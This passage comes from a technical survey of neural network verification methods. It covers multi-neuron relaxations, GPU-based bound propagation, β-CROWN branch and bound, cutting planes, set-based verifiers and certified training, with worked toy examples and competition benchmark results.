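| on | off | (z1 − z2)/2 = x2 | 1 |
| off | on | (z2 − z1)/2 = −x2 | 1 |
| off | off | −(z1 + z2)/2 = −x1 | 1 |

The sum is therefore at most 1, and y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property.

With only two ReLUs, this is the same case analysis as in the first section, but a pair of neurons still has only four cases in a larger network. Choosing the groups is difficult because there are a huge number of possible groups and each inequality adds computation time.

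Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, build these inequalities for only a few neurons. Their method first runs DeepPoly, then scores each unstable neuron with a rule adapted from those that branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose splits. It picks the two or three best-scoring neurons from one layer. For each combination of signs, it bounds every on/off case and keeps the loosest result, as in the table above. A pair of neurons has 4 combinations, a triple has 20 and a group of four has 72, which is why Shmuel and Katz stopped at three. Finally, the method adds the new inequalities to a set of linear programs that tighten the bounds throughout the network.

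They added this to Marabou as a first step before any splitting, and compared it with plain Marabou, which uses DeepPoly alone, and with a version that builds inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons. The test set had 344 robustness queries on six small digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each on two-core machines. The rows for three of the networks show how much the results vary:

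| Network | Queries | DeepPoly alone | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU with products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0.)

Adding a few inequalities helped here, but one network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries solved. The more compute-intensive version solved every query on the network with products and softmax. Shmuel and Katz wrote the all-neuron version themselves, so its poor total is weak evidence of how specialized multi-neuron tools would perform. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy queries, which didn't need the extra bounds.

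### Why GPUs suit the backward pass

Simplex has to carry out its pivots in order, but the backward pass only uses results already computed for earlier layers, so a verifier can handle all neurons of a layer at the same time. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) write the backward step through a layer as one matrix multiplication. The first matrix has a row for each neuron whose bounds the verifier wants, and the second holds that layer's weights.

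For a network with m layers of n neurons, each such multiplication takes about n³ operations. The pass from the last layer goes through m layers, the pass from the layer before it through m − 1, and so on, so the total grows as m²·n³. This growth is polynomial, unlike the worst case for a complete verifier, but the computation still takes far more operations than running the network once.

A GPU can also bound many parts of a split problem at once, because each part is the same network with different values of l and u. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. On the deepest network, a verifier that solved linear programs took 2,855 seconds on average and timed out on 54% of the properties. A verifier that used the same rule for choosing splits, but computed α-CROWN bounds for up to 200 parts at a time, took 82 seconds on average and timed out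 on 1.6%. It examined four times as many parts, but averaged about 0.06 seconds per part instead of 8.

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs. It proved robustness for a residual network with 34 layers and about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. GPUPoly doesn't split the problem into subproblems, so it returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. It is sound for floating-point arithmetic because it computes every coefficient as a small interval that covers all possible rounding.

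### Where memory runs out

Memory is often a bigger problem than speed. To bound one layer in terms of another, the backward pass needs a coefficient for every pair of neurons between them. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 32,768 neurons but, with 3-by-3 filters and 32 input channels, only 9,216 filter weights. A full coefficient matrix between two such layers has more than a billion entries and takes 4.3 GB.

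Müller and colleagues report that standard implementations ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. Most coefficients in a convolutional network are 0 because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. In their example, one neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. GPUPoly computes these patches in advance and stores only the coefficients inside them.

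α-CROWN has something else to store, its slopes. It keeps a separate set for each quantity it bounds and for each part of a split problem, so their number multiplies quickly.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect in June 2026 on two NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 48 GB each, using two techniques from the training of large models. The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. In deeper networks, however, it had to use intervals instead for some hidden neurons, which moved the bounds by up to 792.

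The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each GPU stores half of them, and the two assemble a layer's full weights just before using them. The bounds were identical to the last bit. How much memory this saved depended on the task:

| Task | Weights | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak per GPU, weights divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | wide layers | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
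| CROWN, 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | wide layers | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Branch and bound, 6 layers of 256, 512 parts at a time | 1.5 MB | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| Branch and bound, same network, 4,096 parts at a time | 1.5 MB | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| α-CROWN, large CIFAR-100 residual network | 95 MB | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

Dividing the weights reduced CROWN's peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39%. In branch and bound, it saved no memory and added about 4 MB of overhead. The small digit network has 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes used about 1.5 GB in a batch of 4,096 parts. Based on the two batch sizes, each additional part used about 0.37 MB, so four parts used about as much memory as the network's weights. The residual network needed more than 4 GB for slopes, even though α-CROWN proved the property before any branching.

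None of these runs came near the 48 GB limit, so they show what takes up the memory but not the largest network that would fit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not split the slopes across the GPUs, but they name this as the next step.

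## Branch and bound on GPUs: β-CROWN, cutting planes and input splitting

Without splitting, bound propagation can't prove even y ≤ 2.5 on the toy network, because its upper bound stays at 3. Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one where an unstable ReLU is on and one where it is off, and bounding each again. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. A GPU can bound thousands of these subproblems at once.

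In the toy network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and y = h1 + h2. The search runs as follows:

| Part | Upper bound on y | Its largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole region | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

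The three parts that needed no further split are the leaves of the search tree, and their bounds together prove y ≤ 2.5. An integer-programming solver gets the same numbers, but it solves a linear program for each row, while bound propagation needs one backward pass. The first split did not improve the bound for the half with z1 ≥ 0. The bound there is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where the relaxation still allows h2 = 1 although the true value is 0.

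### What plain bound propagation leaves out

Branch and bound with plain CROWN isn't guaranteed to be complete, even though a network with n unstable ReLUs allows at most n splits in a row, after which everything left is linear.

When the verifier splits on z1 ≤ 0, CROWN sets h1 to 0 and doesn't otherwise use the condition. Its last step still maximizes a linear function over the whole input box, including inputs with z1 > 0, which this branch excludes.

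A network with one input shows how this can leave a verifier stuck. Let x lie in [−1, 1], with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5). The property h2 − h1 ≤ 0.25 is true because h2 is never larger than h1. The subproblem where h1 is off and h2 is on is empty, since no x is both at most 0 and at least 0.5, but CROWN cannot detect this. The difference there is x − 0.5, whose maximum over the whole box is 0.5. This exceeds the limit of 0.25, and no ReLU is left to split.

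Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete. They fixed this by calling a linear-programming solver, which keeps the splits as constraints and detects empty parts. Because the solver is slow, they used it only once 12,000 unresolved parts had accumulated. On three CIFAR-10 networks, their verifier was about 10, 4 and 20 times as fast as the best one based on linear programs.

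### β-CROWN: one multiplier per split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to use the split constraints without a solver. Suppose the verifier is working on the part with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the backward pass has produced the upper bound x1 + 0.5·x2. Over the whole box this is at most 1.5. In this part −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so adding any non-negative multiple β of it gives another valid upper bound:

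x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2

The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|.

| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |

With β = 0.5 the bound is exact, because the point (1, −1) belongs to the part and gives 0.5. A badly chosen β loosens the bound but never makes it wrong. The verifier can therefore tune β by gradient steps, together with the slopes of α-CROWN, and stop at any time.

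In a deeper network every split neuron gets its own β, which enters the backward pass at that neuron's layer. For an upper bound, the step A_new = A · D · W becomes

A_new = (A · D + β · S) · W,

where S has 1 on its diagonal for a neuron split to "on", −1 for a neuron split to "off" and 0 for all others. This adds almost nothing to the cost of a pass.

The multipliers also expose empty parts. In the one-input example, the bound with both constraints is

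x − 0.5 − β1·x + β2·(x − 0.5).

If β1 = 1 + β2, the x terms cancel and −0.5 − 0.5·β2 remains, which falls without limit as β2 grows. Only an empty part can have arbitrarily low upper bounds, so this part is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete, and that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α and β give the same result as a linear program with the split constraints. As with α-CROWN, tuning the pre-activation bounds as well can give tighter bounds than that program. Separate parameters for each hidden neuron's bounds would take too much memory, so neurons in the same layer share them.

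The standard test at the time had three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of parts and the share of timeouts. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
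| Xu and colleagues | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

Wang and colleagues took most of the older figures from the original papers, so the hardware differs, but that can't explain a speedup of 20 times on the Base network or nearly 500 times on the Deep one. The gain comes from throughput. On the Base network, the verifier that used linear programs finished one part every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN finished about 1,760 per second. Most of these properties had also become easier to verify than the averages suggest. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average.

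Stopping the search early turns β-CROWN into a strong incomplete verifier. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, CROWN alone proved 1% of 200 images robust. A method based on semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation but takes far more computation, proved 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. An attack had already shown that at most 76.5% of the images were robust.

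### Choosing which ReLU to split

A poorly chosen split doubles the number of parts and leaves the bounds almost as loose as before. BaBSR scores every unstable ReLU with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound, then splits the one with the highest score. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses those scores only to make a shortlist. It then bounds both halves of each split on the list and keeps the best split. In the table above, FSB cut the tree for the Base network by more than half.

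Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. Trying out splits is expensive, so they do it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects everything below, and then return to a faster rule. In Marabou, the score depends on how many other ReLUs a split fixes. If it fixes a of them in one half and b in the other, the score is

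a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split with values of 9 and 1 for its two halves scores 0.8, while one with 5 and 5 scores 2.3, so the rule prefers splits that help both halves. A half that stays as hard as the original problem would dominate the running time.

Adding lookahead to the BaBSR rule raised the number of queries Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, though it helped little on most of the digit classifiers. The gain was smaller in α,β-CROWN, where the baseline was FSB. On properties that α,β-CROWN proved by branching, Davis and colleagues report average speedups of 15 to 24%, depending on the network, and two more proofs in total. Lookahead saves time only when the search is long. In Marabou, it slowed one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but cut a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

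Another way to choose which neuron to split starts from the corner of the input box where the failed bound is largest. If that corner is not a counterexample, it shows where the relaxation is too loose. In their work on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues measure the gap between each neuron's upper line and its true output at that corner, multiply it by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and split the neuron with the largest product.

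Their example has two neurons with equal coefficients:

| Pre-activation bounds | z at the corner | Upper line there | True output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| −4 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rule based only on range width would split the first neuron, although the second contributes twice as much to the failed bound. In the toy network, the bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1 for any x2. The method breaks the tie by choosing the lowest x2, which is −1, so z1 = 0 and z2 = 2. At that point, the first neuron's line is too high by 1 and the second's is exact, so the method splits on z1.

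The score leaves out errors in the lower lines because α-CROWN can already reduce them by changing the lines' slopes. When the score included these errors, the mean number of parts in the search rose from 578 to 43,855 on the Base-network properties that both versions solved.

Compared with BaBSR, the new method reduced the mean number of parts on the Deep network from 1,699 to 8 but raised it on the Wide network from 33,533 to 52,884. The medians fell by only one, from 1 to 0 on Deep and from 5 to 4 on Wide, so a few hard properties determine both means. FSB had lower means than either rule on both networks, although its trial splits made it slower than the new method on Deep.

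### Cutting planes

A better splitting rule still leaves the relaxation as it was. Cutting planes, the extra inequalities that integer-programming solvers add, tighten it. One for the toy network is the two-neuron inequality from the previous section:

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended β-CROWN to use any such inequality. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. To bound y = h1 + h2, it adds the non-negative quantity (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 − h1 − h2. With a multiplier of 1, h1 and h2 cancel, which leaves y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2 and proves the property without any split.

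A cut may connect neurons in distant layers, and it may contain the binary variables a from the integer program, which are 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. Integer-programming solvers are good at finding these cuts, so Zhang and colleagues ran such a solver on the CPU, with its own branching switched off, while the GPU searched the tree. The GPU added new cuts as they arrived, without waiting for the solver, and worked on the easiest parts of the tree first so that stronger cuts could be ready for the hard ones.

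On the Base network, the mean time fell from β-CROWN's 118 seconds to 4.1 seconds, and the mean number of parts fell from 208,018 to 2,581. Most of the time saved came from the three properties on which β-CROWN had timed out. There were no timeouts on any of the three networks. On large networks, though, the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the part in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

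a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

This is a learned clause, as in NeuralSAT, written as an inequality. The inequality form can tighten bounds even where the verifier has split neither neuron, because the relaxation lets a1 and a3 take fractional values.

But such a cut is often useless within the same tree. If the first split was on neuron 1, the other half of the tree has a1 = 1 throughout, so the inequality holds there anyway. The method, called BICCOS, therefore tries to shorten each cut. It drops the splits that improved the bound least and recomputes the bound with the rest. If fixing neuron 3 as off is enough for the proof, the cut becomes a3 = 1, which helps throughout the tree.

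BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, each starting from different splits, and shares the cuts among them. In the toy network, one tree verifies the property where z1 ≤ 0, so any counterexample must have a1 = 1. Another tree splits on the second neuron first, verifies the property where z2 ≤ 0, and adds the cut a2 = 1. Together, the two cuts fix both neurons on, which gives y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so neither tree needs a second split.

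On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers, BICCOS proved 125 properties, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN with solver cuts each proved 119. At most 168 of the properties could be true, so up to 43 true ones may remain unproved. The gain was larger on one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, where BICCOS proved 54.5% of images robust, compared with 49% for solver cuts and an upper limit of 65%.

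### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails to prove the property for a whole part usually still proves it for some of that part's inputs. On the toy network, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 gives y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box.

On what remains, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and adding the two gives

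y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes regions that the bounds have already ruled out and tightens the pre-activation bounds on the rest. It works whether the search splits ReLUs or inputs. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it reduces both problem size and running time by over 50% for neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controlled system settles into a stable state. These networks have few inputs, so cutting away part of one input's range removes much of the problem.

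### Functions without linear pieces

Splitting a ReLU makes it exactly linear in each branch. Functions such as the sigmoid and the sine have no linear pieces, so a verifier can only cut the range of z into smaller intervals and fit new lines on each. α,β-CROWN does this with its GenBaB component, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. The competition's benchmarks include a set of power-grid networks that combine ReLUs with sigmoids and trigonometric functions.

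Completeness is weaker here, as the function z² shows. Over an interval of width w, the straight line between its endpoints lies above the curve by up to w²/4. Each halving of the interval cuts this gap to a quarter, from 1 on [−1, 1] to 1/4 and then 1/16, but no number of splits brings it to 0. Enough splitting can in principle prove a property that holds with some margin, but the search may never end if the true maximum equals the limit exactly. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, therefore claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

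### Star sets and zonotopes

Another family of verifiers tracks sets instead of bounding one output at a time. These tools propagate the input region through the layers and check whether the resulting set of outputs contains a forbidden one.

A zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the toy network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) are

(z1, z2) = x1·(1, 1) + x2·(1, −1),

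a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). A linear layer only transforms the center and the vectors, which is matrix multiplication and runs well on a GPU. A ReLU would bend the diamond into a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the tool encloses it in a larger one. For bounds of −2 and 2, it uses h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. The two neurons together give y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which is at most 3, the same bound as CROWN's.

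A star set also has a center, vectors and coefficients, but it can put any linear inequalities on the coefficients, so it can represent a ReLU exactly. If the set crosses z = 0, the tool splits it into one star with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, and sets the output to 0 in the second. The toy network ends with four stars, one for each of the triangles in the opening section, and a linear program for each shows that y is at most 2. The exact method therefore lists every activation pattern that some input produces, but when a property is false, it can describe the whole set of counterexamples.

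In the 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues include the developers' descriptions of four tools from this family:

- nnenum uses star sets on a CPU and combines exact sets with cheaper approximations.
- NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries increasingly precise star-set approximations, and computes exact sets last. For large networks it also has a statistical method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.
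- CORA propagates batches of zonotopes on a GPU, splits inputs and neurons at the same time, and repeatedly shrinks the region that could still contain unsafe inputs.
- PyRAT also uses zonotopes. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### Why input splitting suits few inputs

Splitting an input is simple because each half of a box is also a box, so plain bound propagation can fully account for the split without β. One input split can also tighten the bounds of every neuron that depends on that input, whereas splitting a ReLU removes the relaxation error of only one neuron.

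On the toy network, cutting the range of x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 proves y ≤ 2.5 with three boxes:

| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | proved |

The computation needed for input splitting grows with the number of inputs that must be split. Halving the range of every input once produces 4 boxes for the competition's two-input lattice networks, 32 for ACAS Xu, and about 10^925 for a CIFAR image with 3,072 inputs. No single pixel affects the bounds much, so halving one pixel's range leaves two problems almost as hard as the original. Zhang and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests of GCP-CROWN because it calls for input splitting and their cuts support ReLU splitting.

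Input splitting alone also has trouble when a property holds with no margin. The toy network satisfies y ≤ 2, with equality at x1 = x2 = 1, where z2 = 0. In any box with sides of length d that contains this corner, the second ReLU is still unstable and the upper bound is 2 + d/2. The bound gets closer to 2 as the box shrinks but never reaches it. Splitting on the two ReLUs proves the same property with three leaves.

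### How the tree grows when bounds are loose

Loose bounds do little harm in one small network, but their errors add up in a larger one. A network that adds the outputs of 20 copies of the toy network, each with its own two inputs, has an output of at most 40, but its bound before any split is 20 · 3 = 60. Splitting one copy until its bound is exact takes three leaves and lowers the bound on the sum by 1. The copies are independent, so the verifier has to repeat those splits for the next copy in each of the three leaves, and doing this for k copies takes 3^k leaves.

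The times below assume 1,760 parts per second, β-CROWN's rate on the Base network:

| Property of the sum | Copies to settle | Leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 60 | 0 | 1 | under a second |
| at most 50 | 10 | 59,049 | about a minute |
| at most 40.5 | 20 | 3.5 billion | about 46 days |

Every row uses the same network, which has only 40 ReLUs. The closer the claimed limit is to the true maximum, the more relaxation error the verifier has to remove by splitting. With the cut h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 for each copy, the first bound is already 40, which proves all three properties without a split. A GPU ten times as fast would help much less. For the tightest kind of claim, it could handle only about two more copies in the same time.

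## What makes a network provable: unstable neurons, input dimension and training

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 40-ReLU network built from 20 toy copies would occupy a GPU for about 46 days if the claimed limit were tight. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property.

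Ladner and colleagues report the following results for four benchmarks. The last two columns give the number of properties proved and falsified.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, 18 instances | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18, 0 | 15, 0 |
| Lattice networks, 32 instances | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20, 12 | 20, 12 |
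| CIFAR-100 ResNets, 200 instances | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127, 33 | 88, 31 |
| Quadrotor stability, 80 instances | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 68, 12 | 0, 8 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of the largest network and none of the smallest, which has about 500,000 times fewer parameters.

The comparison is uneven because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, removed every image that plain CROWN could already prove, while the VGGNet16 description mentions no such filter. The time limits also differ. These results therefore show only that something other than parameter count must explain the difficulty, not that VGGNet16 is generally easier to verify than a small ResNet.

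### One pixel in a network of 138 million parameters

VGGNet16 classifies ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so it has 150,528 inputs. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark to push verifiers toward larger networks. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the first properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes in more than 95,000 inputs, and didn't cover all the inputs because the competition's file parser couldn't handle that many. The current set goes up to all 150,528. Bak picked the images and the pixels at random.

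Neither the 2022 report nor the 2026 report states ε for this benchmark. This matters because robustness to a tiny change in every input can be easier to verify than robustness to a large change in ten pixels. The 18 proofs show that verifiers can process a network of this size, but not how large a change the network tolerates.

Most of VGGNet16's parameters also add little to the size of the search. Its three fully connected layers have about 124 million of the 138 million parameters but only 8,192 ReLUs. The convolutional layers have only about 15 million parameters but about 13.5 million ReLUs, because they reuse each filter at every position in the image. Extra weights slow each pass through the network, while an extra unstable ReLU can double the number of parts to check.

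When one pixel changes, most of those ReLUs can't be unstable. The first layer applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel affects 9 positions per filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. In the second layer, which is the same size, it affects 1,600. The other neurons in these layers keep the values they have for the original image, so the verifier never has to branch on them. The change reaches every neuron in the fully connected layers, but it may be too small there to turn many of them on or off.

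### How the region decides which ReLUs are unstable

For a neuron in the first layer this is simple arithmetic. Let z0 be its weighted sum for the original image, and let some of the inputs move by at most ε. Then

z0 − ε·Σ|w_i| ≤ z ≤ z0 + ε·Σ|w_i|,

where the sum covers only the inputs that may change. The ReLU is unstable if z0 is closer to 0 than ε·Σ|w_i|.

A 3-by-3 filter over three colors has 27 inputs. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and every input can change by up to ε = 0.01, z can move by up to 0.027. If only one pixel can change, its three values can move z by up to 0.003. A neuron with z0 = 0.01 is therefore unstable in the first case and stable in the second. Wide ranges in early layers then make more neurons unstable in later layers.

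The region's size can therefore make the same network trivial or intractable to verify. The OVAL team used this to build oval21, a benchmark in which every instance is meant to be hard. For each image, they searched for two radii: the largest ε at which an attack fails, and the smallest at which a standard triangle relaxation fails to prove robustness. Instances are easy well below both radii, where a single bound proves robustness, and well above both, where an attack finds a counterexample. The team set ε two-thirds of the way from the smaller radius to the larger.

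### Few inputs, and inputs that matter

Unlike VGGNet16, the lattice networks have only two inputs and a region that covers the whole range of each, from −2 to 2. Such a network computes up to 64 linear functions, takes the smallest value within each of up to 64 groups, and outputs the largest of those minimums. The resulting function is simple, because it is linear on each of at most about two million pieces of the plane. The pieces are separated by the lines where two of the linear functions are equal, and 64 functions give at most 2,016 such lines.

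The 67 million parameters come mostly from the file format. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, who proposed the benchmark, stacked the parallel paths of each network into ordinary fully connected layers because many tools accept only those, and this fills the weight matrices with zeros. The networks have two inputs, so even sampling works well. SobolBox, which samples inputs and can't prove anything, gave the right answer on all 32.

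Having few inputs isn't enough, though, as the quadrotor benchmark shows. Its network has six, and PyRAT still proved nothing.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tried to measure the sources of difficulty separately. They estimate five quantities for each instance:

- the smallest margin found by sampling, where the margin is the correct class's lead over the runner-up
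- how far the interval bound falls below that margin, relative to the margin
- the share of unstable neurons
- the number of different linear behaviors that sampling finds in the region
- the effective number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive

For the toy network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the true smallest margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The difference is 2, so the relative gap is 2/0.5 = 4. Troxell and colleagues measured relative gaps above 200,000 in 16 of the 90 instances in a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers.

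The effective number of inputs comes from the gradient g of the margin:

(Σ|g_i|)² / Σg_i²

The measure is 4 for a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0). Seven oval21 instances scored above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers tested could prove any one of them. When the measure was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often the verifiers timed out. So the number of unstable ReLUs can also mislead, though it is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters.

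Troxell and colleagues also built networks whose robustness they could prove on paper. One design makes size irrelevant. Suppose an input x varies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first layers compute

t + ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6).

This equals t throughout the region. The rest of the network therefore receives a constant, so the output doesn't vary, however large that part is. Four verifiers proved all five such instances in 4 to 6 seconds on average, and the fifth verifier didn't support the networks.

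Another design can be hard to verify even with very few neurons. It takes the larger of ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x), where x ranges from −1 to 1. The result is 0.1 + |x|, so it is never below 0.1. But each ReLU can be 0 for some x, so a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being 0 at once. Troxell and colleagues combined many such pairs into 14 instances. PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. They ran every tool on a CPU, which puts the GPU tools at a disadvantage. PyRAT did badly on the quadrotor network but came first here, so difficulty also depends on the verifier.

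### Training a network to be provable

Networks can be trained to have narrower ranges and fewer unstable neurons, which should make proofs easier. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, a digit classifier produced by certified training had less than a quarter as many unstable ReLUs as one trained on attacks, and MIPVerify was far faster on it.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network scores the correct class too low. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst input that an attack finds near each training image. Certified training computes it from a guaranteed bound. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), each training step works as follows:

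1. Take a training image and let every pixel value move by up to ε.
2. Pass the resulting intervals through the network.
3. From the output intervals, compute the lowest possible margin between the correct class and each other class.
4. Compute the loss as if the network had produced those margins, and change the weights to reduce it.

With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose the worst input an attack finds has a margin of 2, while the interval lower bound on the margin is −1. The corresponding losses are 0.13 and 1.31. The true worst-case loss lies between these two values, since the attack may have missed a worse input and interval bounds are loose.

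MTL-IBP, a method that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two:

loss = (1 − λ)·(loss on the attack) + λ·(loss from the intervals)

With λ = 0.1, the example gives 0.25. A larger λ favors networks that are easier to verify over more accurate ones.

When the developers of α,β-CROWN trained the CIFAR-100 ResNets in 2022, certified training alone produced networks with low accuracy that interval bounds could easily verify, which made them useless for a competition. Adversarial training alone produced what the developers called "unverifiable models". Mixing the two methods worked best, and α,β-CROWN could prove more images robust on the mixed networks than on the purely certified ones. The two networks still in use classify 54.57% and 53.24% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 1/255, an attack failed on about 40% of the test images and CROWN alone proved about 29%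 robust, which leaves roughly ten percentage points for branch and bound to resolve.

(The 2022 report lists 10.1 and 15.2 million parameters for these networks, four times the later figures. A parameter usually takes four bytes, so the older numbers may be file sizes in megabytes.)

In 2019, Xiao, one of MIPVerify's developers, and colleagues directly targeted unstable neurons during training. A ReLU with bounds l and u is unstable exactly when the product l·u is negative, so they added a term to the loss that falls as the product rises. For example, a neuron with bounds −0.2 and 1 has a product of −0.2. Raising its bias by 0.3 shifts the bounds to 0.1 and 1.3, so the product becomes 0.13 and the neuron is always on. Stabilizing neurons makes the network easier to verify but not necessarily more robust, so the added term has to be combined with some form of robust training.

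### What certified training costs

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The accuracies and timeouts below come from Ladner and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. The last column adds the timeouts, giving the share if every undecided image were robust.

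| Network | Data and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
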